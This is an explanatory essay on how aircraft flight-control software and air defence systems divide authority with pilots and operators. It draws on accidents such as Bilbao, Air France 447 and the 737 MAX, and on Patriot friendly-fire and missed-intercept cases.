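That provision for emergencies is a large part of the argument for hard limits. A pilot pulling up to miss a mountain needs to hold an angle of attack just below the stall. In an A320, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and the computers hold the aircraft close to that angle. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to find that angle by feel and ease off whenever the stick shaker starts.

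### How the limits work in flight

When everything on an A320 is working, the computers follow a set of rules called normal law. The stick's position sets a load factor, which is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and the computers move the elevators to produce it. They limit the load factor to 2.5 g with the flaps up, and the bank angle to 67 degrees. These limits closely match, because a level turn at a bank angle of *φ* needs a load factor of 1/cos *φ*, which is 2.56 at 67 degrees.

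With the flaps fully extended, angle-of-attack protection begins at 12 degrees and the angle cannot pass 15, according to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's CIAIAC. Between those angles, the stick sets an angle of attack instead of a load factor. A separate function, alpha floor, applies full engine power at 13 degrees, but not below 100 feet on landing.

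If enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft drops into alternate law, which keeps the load limit but loses the hard limit on angle of attack. In direct law, the control surfaces simply follow the stick, and the pilot has to trim by hand. If all the computers fail, the pilot has only a mechanical backup, the trim wheel and the rudder.

Boeing's 777 and 787 also have three modes. In normal mode, the aircraft tends to return to the speed the pilot has trimmed it for, so a pilot who lets it slow down has to pull harder and harder. Near the stall, the computers stop the pilot from trimming that force away. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level. The pilot can override both protections by continuing to pull or turn.

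| Condition | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 and 787 |
|---|---|---|
| All systems working | Normal law: hard limits on angle of attack, load, pitch and bank | Normal mode: rising forces near the stall, at excessive speed and in steep banks |
| Some data or computers lost | Alternate law: load limit remains, hard limit on angle of attack goes | Secondary mode: the soft limits go |
| Further failures | Direct law: no limits | Direct mode: no limits |

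### Where the simple contrast fails

Airbus computers can override pilots to enforce flight limits only until they flag their data as unreliable. After that, pilots are as free to stall an Airbus as a Boeing. Pilots can also remove the limits on purpose, as the Lufthansa crew with frozen vanes did in 2014 by switching off a data unit.

Limits can also fail while still active. Perpignan is the clearest example, since the A320 was in normal law but two jammed vanes had made its protection useless. *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (AIN, 2010) reported from the official findings that the pilots were too busy improvising the check to notice the jam.

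Boeing also departed from its own list of principles with MCAS, which moved the stabiliser while the pilot was pulling the other way. The 737's designers chose automation without using the redundancy that the plane's second vane offered. Kahn and colleagues add that Boeing communicated the change poorly, and so may have broken its principle of designing for what pilots have already learned. Pilots had final authority only in that they could cut power to the trim motor.

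### The case for hard limits

On 12 February 2009 the crew of a Colgan Air Q400, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, let the speed fall until the stick shaker, a stall warning, started. The captain pulled back, the opposite of what a stall requires. A device called a stick pusher then pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against it until the aircraft was out of control. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died. The pusher had activated correctly, but the captain was able to overpower it, which a hard limit would have prevented.

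A pilot's inputs can also destroy an aircraft. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300 leaving New York, flew into another airliner's wake, and the first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side. The loads tore off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The NTSB blamed the rudder inputs and also cited the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training. The A300 came before Airbus's fly-by-wire designs, but the A320's limits on pitch and bank would not have prevented this accident, so hard limits protect only against the dangers their designers chose to cover.

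When a limit works, the result is usually a minor incident. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 approaching Paris in July 2012. The speed fell without the crew noticing, the protection activated, and the aircraft was undamaged.

On 6 July 2013 the pilots of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, made a similar error and let their speed drop too low on the approach to San Francisco. They expected the autothrottle to add power, but it was in a mode that prevented this. The aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. Alpha floor has no such mode, but it is disabled below 100 feet, so it might have acted too late to help.

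Defenders of soft limits also have a strong example. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine over the Pacific. The crew did not correct the roll that followed, and the aircraft fell from 41,000 feet to about 9,500. Pulling out of the dive subjected it to about 5 g, twice its design limit. Parts of the tail broke off and two people were seriously hurt, but the aircraft landed in San Francisco.

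The geometry of a pull-out shows what a hard limit would have cost. An aircraft flying at speed *V* and pulling *n* g follows a curve with a radius of roughly

*V*² ÷ (*g* × (*n* − 1))

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 150 metres a second follows an arc with a radius of about 1,530 metres at 2.5 g and 570 metres at 5 g. Levelling out from a 30-degree dive therefore takes about 205 metres of height at 2.5 g and 77 at 5 g. If the ground is 100 metres below, the pilot can survive only by exceeding the 2.5 g limit, and only if the wings hold. But such emergencies are rare, and pilots far more often pull too hard or fly too slowly. A bank limit might also have stopped the 747 from rolling over.

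### Iberia 1456: two pilots pulling, one limit

The strongest evidence against hard limits comes from a landing at Bilbao on 7 February 2001. An Iberia A320 with 143 people aboard was approaching at night in turbulence. A pilot with 423 total flying hours was at the controls, supervised by the captain.

In the last few seconds the aircraft flew through a downdraught and then a strong updraught. Both pilots pulled back to slow the descent and raise the nose for landing, but the nose did not rise. The captain selected full power too late, below 50 feet. The aircraft hit the runway nose first, descending at 1,200 feet a minute, with a peak load of 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed, one passenger was seriously injured, and the aircraft, which had flown only 1,149 hours, was beyond economic repair.

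No sensor had failed. The angle of attack never exceeded 10 degrees, and the protection should have started at 12. But this software version, L80, did not compare the measured angle with the threshold. It compared an anticipated one:

anticipated angle = measured angle + rate of increase × *f*

The factor *f* depended on how far the pilots pulled back the stick. It was 0 up to 5 degrees, rose steadily to 1 at 10 degrees, and stayed at 1 beyond that. Airbus had added it so that protection would start earlier in violent manoeuvres, when the aircraft can quickly reach a high angle of attack.

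The two sticks on an A320 move independently, and the computers add their movements together. Suppose the angle is 9 degrees and rising at 3.5 degrees a second, about the average rate CIAIAC found in the critical second. Suppose also that each pilot pulls the stick back 6 degrees.

- With one pilot pulling, *f* is 0.2 and the anticipated angle is 9.7 degrees, so nothing happens.
- With both pulling, the computers count 12 degrees of stick. *f* is 1 and the anticipated angle is 12.5 degrees, so the protection starts.

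Once active, the protection would end only if someone pushed the stick forward, which no pilot would do just above a runway. A second feature probably made matters worse. The protection damped phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft swaps speed for height and back again, by lowering the nose when the aircraft slowed down. At Bilbao the wind shifted towards a tailwind, the airspeed dropped, and the software may have treated the drop as part of a phugoid.

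Airbus put the recorded stick movements and estimated winds into a simulator, which reproduced the aircraft's behavior with the software it had been flying, but not with older software that lacked the anticipation term. The aircraft had therefore behaved as its designers specified, but they had not considered two pilots pulling back on their sticks in gusts near the ground. The investigators judged the anticipation term suitable for other phases of flight but wrong for the last part of an approach.

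The pilots share some responsibility. Each stick has a button that cancels the other stick's input, and neither pilot used it, although a "dual input" warning was sounding. The investigators asked Iberia to train crews better on this. But the design made the mistake easy to make. Boeing links its two control columns, so each pilot would have felt the other pulling, and the computers would not have added the two movements together.

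As an interim measure, Airbus told crews to land with less flap in gusty conditions, which raises the threshold to 14.5 degrees, and to fly at least 10 knots faster than the usual minimum. It then removed the anticipation term from the A320 and made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reported that this was the second change to the protection on the A320 and A319. A similar accident had happened in Canada in September 1999, when the protection prevented an A320 from landing gently in turbulence, and the aircraft touched down short of the runway and struck construction barriers.

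Stall protection is most valuable at low speed and high angles of attack, which are also the conditions of every landing. At Bilbao, the pilots immediately needed two or three degrees more angle of attack, which would not have stalled the aircraft. If the automation had blocked the same command at a higher altitude, the aircraft would have lost a little height.

### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 struck a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

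Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, almost immediately. The NTSB credited this decision with keeping electrical power available and the aircraft in normal law, which preserved the stall protection. Without that protection, a pilot in his position could easily have stalled, because he was flying more slowly than he intended, with no engine power to speed up, while looking for a place to land.

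In the final seconds, however, the protection limited him too. He pulled the stick fully back to soften the landing, but the damping feature that may have pushed the nose down at Bilbao reduced the effect of his command. The aircraft struck the water at 12.5 feet a second, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed when it showed the A320 could survive a ditching. The impact tore open the rear fuselage and seriously injured a flight attendant.

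The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown mainly to the low airspeed, which had brought the aircraft into the protected range. Sullenberger has since said that, without the damping feature, he could have raised the nose a little more and hit the water less hard. Both accounts can be right. The software probably reduced his lift at the very end, but it also removed the risk of a stall during the minutes before that. Nobody can replay the flight without the protection, so the flight is weak evidence for either company's position.

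### Air France 447: automation that hands over

Automation can also disconnect when its sensor data appears unreliable, leaving the crew in control. On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the three readings disagreed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The aircraft was flying level at a normal speed, and nothing else was wrong with it.

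The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The co-pilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up, and it climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

In normal law, pulling the stick back would not have stalled the aircraft. The crew may have been used to that protection, and pilots who fly for years with a limit that never fails have little reason to watch their angle of attack. Kahn and colleagues report the concern that such automation erodes pilots' skills by giving them fewer chances to fly by hand in difficult conditions. They also stress the cockpit design, which gave the crew so many alerts that the stall was hard to recognise.

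The stall warning was misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, though the aircraft was still stalled. The vanes that measure angle of attack need moving air to line up with, so the computers treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, as it sometimes was during the fall. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the vane readings again, and the warning came back. When he pulled up, it stopped. The rule discarded valid readings because nobody had expected an airliner to fly at such an extreme angle.

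The designers had the automation hand control to the pilots because an autopilot that follows a false airspeed can crash an aircraft, and the computers could not determine which of three conflicting readings was correct. The software could instead have safely held the existing pitch and engine power for a minute while it announced the fault, since pilots learn to respond to unreliable airspeed by setting known values for both. The angle-of-attack vanes were still working, so in principle the protection against stalling could have stayed on after the speed readings failed.

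Withdrawing automation works if the person who takes over knows what has failed and has practised flying without the automation. The Lufthansa crew of 2014 had an hour to work out the fault and chose when to disable the protection. The Air France crew lost theirs without warning, at night and in turbulence.

### What accident data can show

A large difference in safety between the two approaches might show up in the accident record, since both companies' aircraft have made hundreds of millions of flights, but the aircraft are hard to compare. The obvious comparison, between the A320 and the 737, reveals little about hard and soft limits because the 737 is not fly-by-wire in pitch and has neither the A320's hard limits nor the 777's soft ones. The 777 and 787 are the proper test of Boeing's approach, but they mostly fly long routes, with fewer take-offs and landings per flight hour and often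 with more experienced crews.

Airbus's yearly accident statistics show that the newest generation of airliners loses control in flight much less often than the previous one. Airbus attributes this largely to flight envelope protection. It counts Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft protection, in the newest generation, so the figures are evidence for envelope protection in general but not for hard protection over soft.

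Fatal crashes are also too rare for a reliable comparison. Suppose two fleets each make 100 million flights, with true rates of 0.10 and 0.06 fatal crashes per million. The expected totals are 10 and 6. The standard deviation of the difference is √(10 + 6) = 4, as large as the difference itself, so the worse fleet could easily have the better record. Only a few of those crashes would be related to limits on the pilot's commands. The 787's first fatal crash, Air India flight 171 in June 2025, followed the loss of fuel to both engines, so it provides no evidence about soft limits.

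Accident counts also leave out the times a limit saved an aircraft. The A321 near Paris has an incident report only because French investigators chose to write one.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that different design philosophies carry different risks and "are not necessarily inherently better or worse". Their evidence is two case studies, MCAS for Boeing and flight 447 for Airbus, along with the good safety record and wide use of both companies' aircraft. This supports the view that both approaches are good enough to make flying very safe. Any remaining gap between them is too small for this evidence to detect, so it does not show that they are equally safe.

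More usefully, they argue that either approach can succeed if the company applies it throughout design and training and explains any exception to the pilots. They extend this argument to the Patriot and Aegis missile systems. MCAS supports the argument, because it was an exception that Boeing did not explain. The Bilbao accident fits less well, because Airbus followed its own philosophy there and that philosophy was part of the problem.

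### Auto GCAS: taking control for a few seconds

The US Air Force lets software override fighter pilots, who are used to having final authority. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and steers the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot is about to hit it.

Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns because g-forces drain blood from the brain. They are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, Shapiro describes an F-16 student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left before it would have hit the ground,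 the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb.

The system works in four steps:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and performance, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
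4. When the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot's flying, and third to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and dive at targets, so a system that pulled up too early would be a nuisance in training and a danger in combat, and pilots would switch it off. It therefore waits until the last instant when recovery is still possible. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says in *Auto GCAS* that pilots can also override it.

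Waiting makes the automatic system's decision more accurate, as well as making pilots more tolerant of it. Several seconds before impact, most diving pilots are about to pull up, so an automatic climb would usually be a false activation. By the last instant, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the lack of response is strong evidence of an emergency. The delay therefore raises *p*, the probability in the earlier formula that the emergency is real, and does no harm as long as the aircraft can still recover.

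A false activation of Auto GCAS also does limited harm, since the aircraft climbs for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. MCAS pushed the aircraft towards the ground and could do so repeatedly. Auto GCAS could still cause trouble in close formation or under fire. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database rather than a sensor that detects the ground. It would not help against an obstacle missing from the database, and a wrong GPS position could make it activate falsely or too late.

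In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, so the true failure rate is probably below about 3 ÷ 1,670, or one in 560. That is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but the tests did not measure how often the system would pull up needlessly over years of ordinary flying.

The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. By 2016 it had saved four pilots. The most recent total, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, dates from 2022 and was still being cited by The Aviationist in November 2025, so the current figure may be higher. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that flying into the ground causes three quarters of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The saves are better evidence than the estimate, because in each one investigators could see that the aircraft was heading for the ground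 and the pilot was not responding.

The software was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme after a faulty study of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted crashes without adjusting for flying hours. After making that adjustment, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react. His analysis persuaded the Air Force to resume the programme.

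The Navy and Marine Corps took even longer. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reported that they had finished evaluating a version for older F/A-18 Hornets, including 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations. The Navy acknowledged that such a system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. According to Aviation Week, the Navy will now start fitting Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers. A Navy test director told Naval Aviation News (2026) that the Hornet system does not replace disciplined flight planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version.

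### Choosing between pilot and software case by case

Airbus and Boeing both settle in advance whether the pilot or the automation has final authority when they disagree. Some researchers would instead have the aircraft give authority in each case to whichever has better evidence. Airbus's fix after Bilbao is a small step in this direction, because pilots can now override the protection more easily near the ground.

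In *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, Curran, Kennings and Shin argue that Boeing gave priority to the software in the 737 MAX's original MCAS and to the pilot in the repaired one, and that either fixed choice leaves a single point of failure. They propose an alternative, SA-MCAS, which estimates the angle of attack in two ways that don't rely on the vanes alone. One uses the aircraft's motion through the air, and the other uses a mathematical model of how it flies. If the two estimates agree, the software compares them with each vane's reading and discards any vane that is too far off. It then acts on the remaining data, as often as necessary.

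The researchers tested all three versions in a flight simulator. In some runs they gave one vane a sudden, constant or growing error, and in others they made the simulated pilot pull up into a stall.

| Test | Original MCAS | Repaired MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in one vane | Crashes once the error is large or lasts long enough | No crash | No crash |
| Pilot stalls the aircraft: longest reaction time that still allows recovery | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

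The repaired MCAS does worse in the stall test because it can act only once. SA-MCAS gives the pilot back the 1.7 seconds without the original MCAS's vulnerability to a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

The result depends heavily on the simulated pilot, who follows a script and corrects the trim by turning the hand wheel 3.5 times a second. At 18 turns per degree, undoing one full MCAS movement of 2.5 degrees takes 45 turns, or 13 seconds of very fast cranking. Real crews reach for the thumb switches first. The simulations also gave the aircraft only one fault at a time, and the stress tests put errors in only one vane, so the claim that SA-MCAS can handle two bad vanes rests on its design rather than on test results. The paper also states that the original MCAS had no cutoff switch, although the crew of Lion Air 43 saved their aircraft with the cutout switches.

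MCAS was meant to make the control column feel heavier, so the stall test also measures something it was never meant to do. If MCAS could act repeatedly to rescue a pilot, it would become a stall protection system and regain much of the authority that regulators removed. Even then, SA-MCAS fails if the pilot takes more than about six seconds to react.

A more general difficulty is that SA-MCAS evaluates only the sensors, not the pilot. If the sensors pass its check and show a stall, the software acts. A similar check on the vanes would have changed nothing at Bilbao, where every sensor was accurate and neither pilot was wrong to pull back. To choose between the pilot and the software, a system would need some estimate of what the pilot is trying to do and whether it makes sense so close to a runway. Engineers would have to specify that in advance, and the Airbus designers made their mistake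 at that step.

When the estimates and the vanes disagree, SA-MCAS discards the data and does nothing. That is a reasonable default for MCAS, which the aircraft can fly without, but a system that has to act would need a different fallback. The estimates can also be wrong when the sensors they rely on fail, as the airspeed tubes did when they iced up on flight 447. Pilots would find software that sometimes yields to them and sometimes does not harder to predict than either an Airbus or a Boeing.

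Curran and colleagues suggest teaching pilots how the system works and letting them disable it if it misbehaves. They concede that this may seem to contradict their aim of giving neither the pilot nor the software permanent priority. The pilot would make the final decision, with only a few seconds to work out whether the software was wrong.

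## Air defence systems that fired on friends or ignored a real missile

A pilot who doubts the software can often check the horizon or another instrument, but an air defence operator may have only a symbol on a radar screen, and a minute or less to decide whether it represents a missile or an allied aircraft. The US Army's Patriot, a mobile land-based system, and the US Navy's Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, have both been in service since the 1980s. Crews of both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat (false activations), and in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a real missile (a false rejection).

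### What the crew hands over in each mode

The computer joins successive radar detections of an object into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and course. The crew or the software then identifies the track and decides whether to fire. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two systems divide this work between crew and software.

| Level of automation | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
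| Manual identification | Operator labels each track friendly, unknown or hostile | Same |
| Automatic identification | Computer assigns the label | Computer assigns the label, and can also query aircraft in a chosen area and drop false tracks |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Computer ranks the threats, operator fires | Computer alerts the crew to threats, operator fires (Auto SM) |
| Automatic engagement | Computer fires unless an operator stops it | Computer fires unless an operator stops it (Auto-Special) |

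Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder is meant to answer. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders can fail.

The Aegis Drop-Track rule removes a track from the operator's display if it meets preset criteria for being false, such as those for weather clutter. This spares the crew from examining rain showers during an attack. But a real missile might meet the same criteria, and the crew would then have no symbol to question, whereas a mislabelled track would still be on the screen.

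Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, much of that time for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him where its automatic firing logic came from. The source was Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little other traffic to confuse with its targets, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have done comparatively little harm. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode.

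Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance had made that mode the default. Hawley's main technical complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence its logic while it runs.

### Dhahran: a clock error that hid a Scud

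On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery covering the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the software handled time.

After the radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the software predicted where it should appear next. The radar then processed signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate, so that the computer didn't have to process irrelevant objects. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

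The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting off the remaining digits lost about one part in 1,048,576. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

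360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the gate from the target. The last column scales up an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
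| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At GAO's figure of 3,750 miles an hour for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the target well outside the gate. Once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, the target was outside it and the system could no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

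The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 why Patriot's clock error did not cancel out when the software subtracted one time from another to measure an interval. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the code but not others, so the software subtracted a time with the error from a time without it. If both times had contained the same error, the interval would have been almost correct.

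Designers had expected Patriot to face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to move every few hours, but in Saudi Arabia it faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound and stayed in one place for days. The filter therefore worked when the crew switched it on, then got steadily worse without any warning. After about 20 hours, it would have rejected every Scud.

The Israeli data reached the Army's Patriot project office on 11 February, two weeks before the strike. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but never used the data to work out when the system would stop tracking. The data showed the range gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours, which extrapolates to 50 percent, enough to lose the target, after 20 hours. On 21 February officials warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did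 not say how long that was because they assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to do this every eight hours would have been enough.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions.

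According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the operators saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF query got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Several faults lay behind that display:

- The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, reflecting the known threat from Iraq.
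- The Tornado's transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.

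The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to engage early and to trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The crew did follow procedures, but this explanation leaves out the criteria that led the system to classify a descending aircraft as a missile.

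After this, Hawley reports, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to let commanders check again before firing.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's radar seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

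The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could jointly produce such false missile tracks when following the same aircraft. The batteries' agreement was therefore weak evidence, because a single cause could mislead both, as when two vanes freeze.

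### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on science, reviewed Patriot's record in the war and called the missile defence a substantial success in its published summary. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The friendly-fire incidents also included a US aircraft's attack on a Patriot battery that the pilot mistook for an enemy one. The Board found three shortfalls behind the incidents. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures, built for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft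 flew some 41,000 sorties.

Those two counts, nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, explain much of the difficulty. Suppose a classifier recognises 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of friendly sorties. Both rates are illustrative, since Patriot's actual figures are not public. The expected numbers are

9 × 0.99 ≈ 9 true alarms

41,000 × 0.001 = 41 false alarms

Only about 18 percent of the alarms would be real, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft. An operator who trusted every alarm would shoot at more than four friendly aircraft for each missile. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,600 sorties.

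A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. An IFF query, for example, would help if enemy missiles never answered it and the failures of some friendly aircraft to answer were unrelated to the classifier's errors.

| Friendly aircraft that fail to answer | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| All (IFF not working) | 41 | 18% |
| 10 percent | 4.1 | 68% |
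| 1 percent | 0.4 | 96% |

Good IFF would make the classifier's alarms trustworthy. But one fault at the battery, such as missing codes, can stop it receiving replies from any aircraft, which puts the crew back in the situation in the first row. Crews need to know when this has happened, because they should then trust the same alarm much less.

The real system did far better than the example. It wrongly destroyed two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but these made up two of the 11 engagements in Hawley's total. The Board also noted that one sortie can pass many radars, so batteries may have had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft.

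Firing can be right even when most alarms are false. By the earlier rule for weighing the two harms, a crew facing an 18 percent chance of a real missile should fire if letting one through is at least 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friend. The strike on Dhahran killed 28 people, while the Tornado carried two, but Dhahran was the deadliest Scud strike of its war, and most missiles do much less damage. It is better to raise the share of real alarms through simple measures, such as the safe corridors for returning aircraft that the Board recommended.

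Commanders instead made it much harder to fire, which lowered the risk of firing wrongly but raised the risk of failing to fire at a real missile. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley judges that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval. In his view the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and did no harm only because no more missiles came.

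### A launch command with nothing broken

Fixing the classifier would not prevent every false launch. Before the United States deployed its national missile defence system, analysts used Leveson's hazard-analysis method to look for ways it might launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson's 2011 book illustrates the results with a fictional system modelled on the real one.

The important command in the example, "fire enable", lets a launch station accept an order to fire. The fire control computer sends it when an operator has entered a "weapons free" command and the system has at least one active track. This rule is sensible as long as an active track means that a threat is present.

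The software could retire a track when the radar had not detected the object for some time, when its predicted impact time had passed, or when an interceptor had hit it. Operators could choose which of these conditions to use, and nobody had considered that if they deselected them all, old tracks would stay active indefinitely. If someone then entered "weapons free" by mistake, the computer would immediately send the fire-enable command with no target in the sky, even though every part had worked as specified.

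Another risk came from regular tests in which crews connected simulators in place of live interceptors. The launch station reported which were connected, but for a short time after a change, the fire control computer still had the old status. It could then send a fire-enable command meant for a simulator to a live interceptor.

The launch would still have needed an order to fire, so neither route would have caused an accident by itself, and the analysis gives no probability for either. But the enabling step deserves attention because, in the F/A-18 shootdown, the order that made the launchers ready was enough to release a missile. According to Leveson, two people did the analysis in about five months and found so many possible scenarios that officials delayed testing and deployment by six months to deal with them.

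### Badly trained crews or badly developed software

Hawley explains the 2003 shootdowns mainly by what the Army asked of its operators. After the 1991 war, the Army trusted the automatic mode more while reducing crews' experience and training. Crews trained mostly on rote drills, so they could follow the procedure for an alarm but had little practice in judging whether it was false. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

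People are poor at staying alert while a machine works correctly for hours, and they understand a situation less well when they have not been handling it themselves. Hawley had described these problems in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. Kahn and colleagues note in support that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

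Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks years further back, at how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon has usually specified requirements first, then had a contractor design and build the system, and only then tested it with operators. Software engineers call this the waterfall model. By the time soldiers or sailors discover a problem, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this approach produces confusing displays, hides conditions the designers did not foresee, and leaves known hazards in place.

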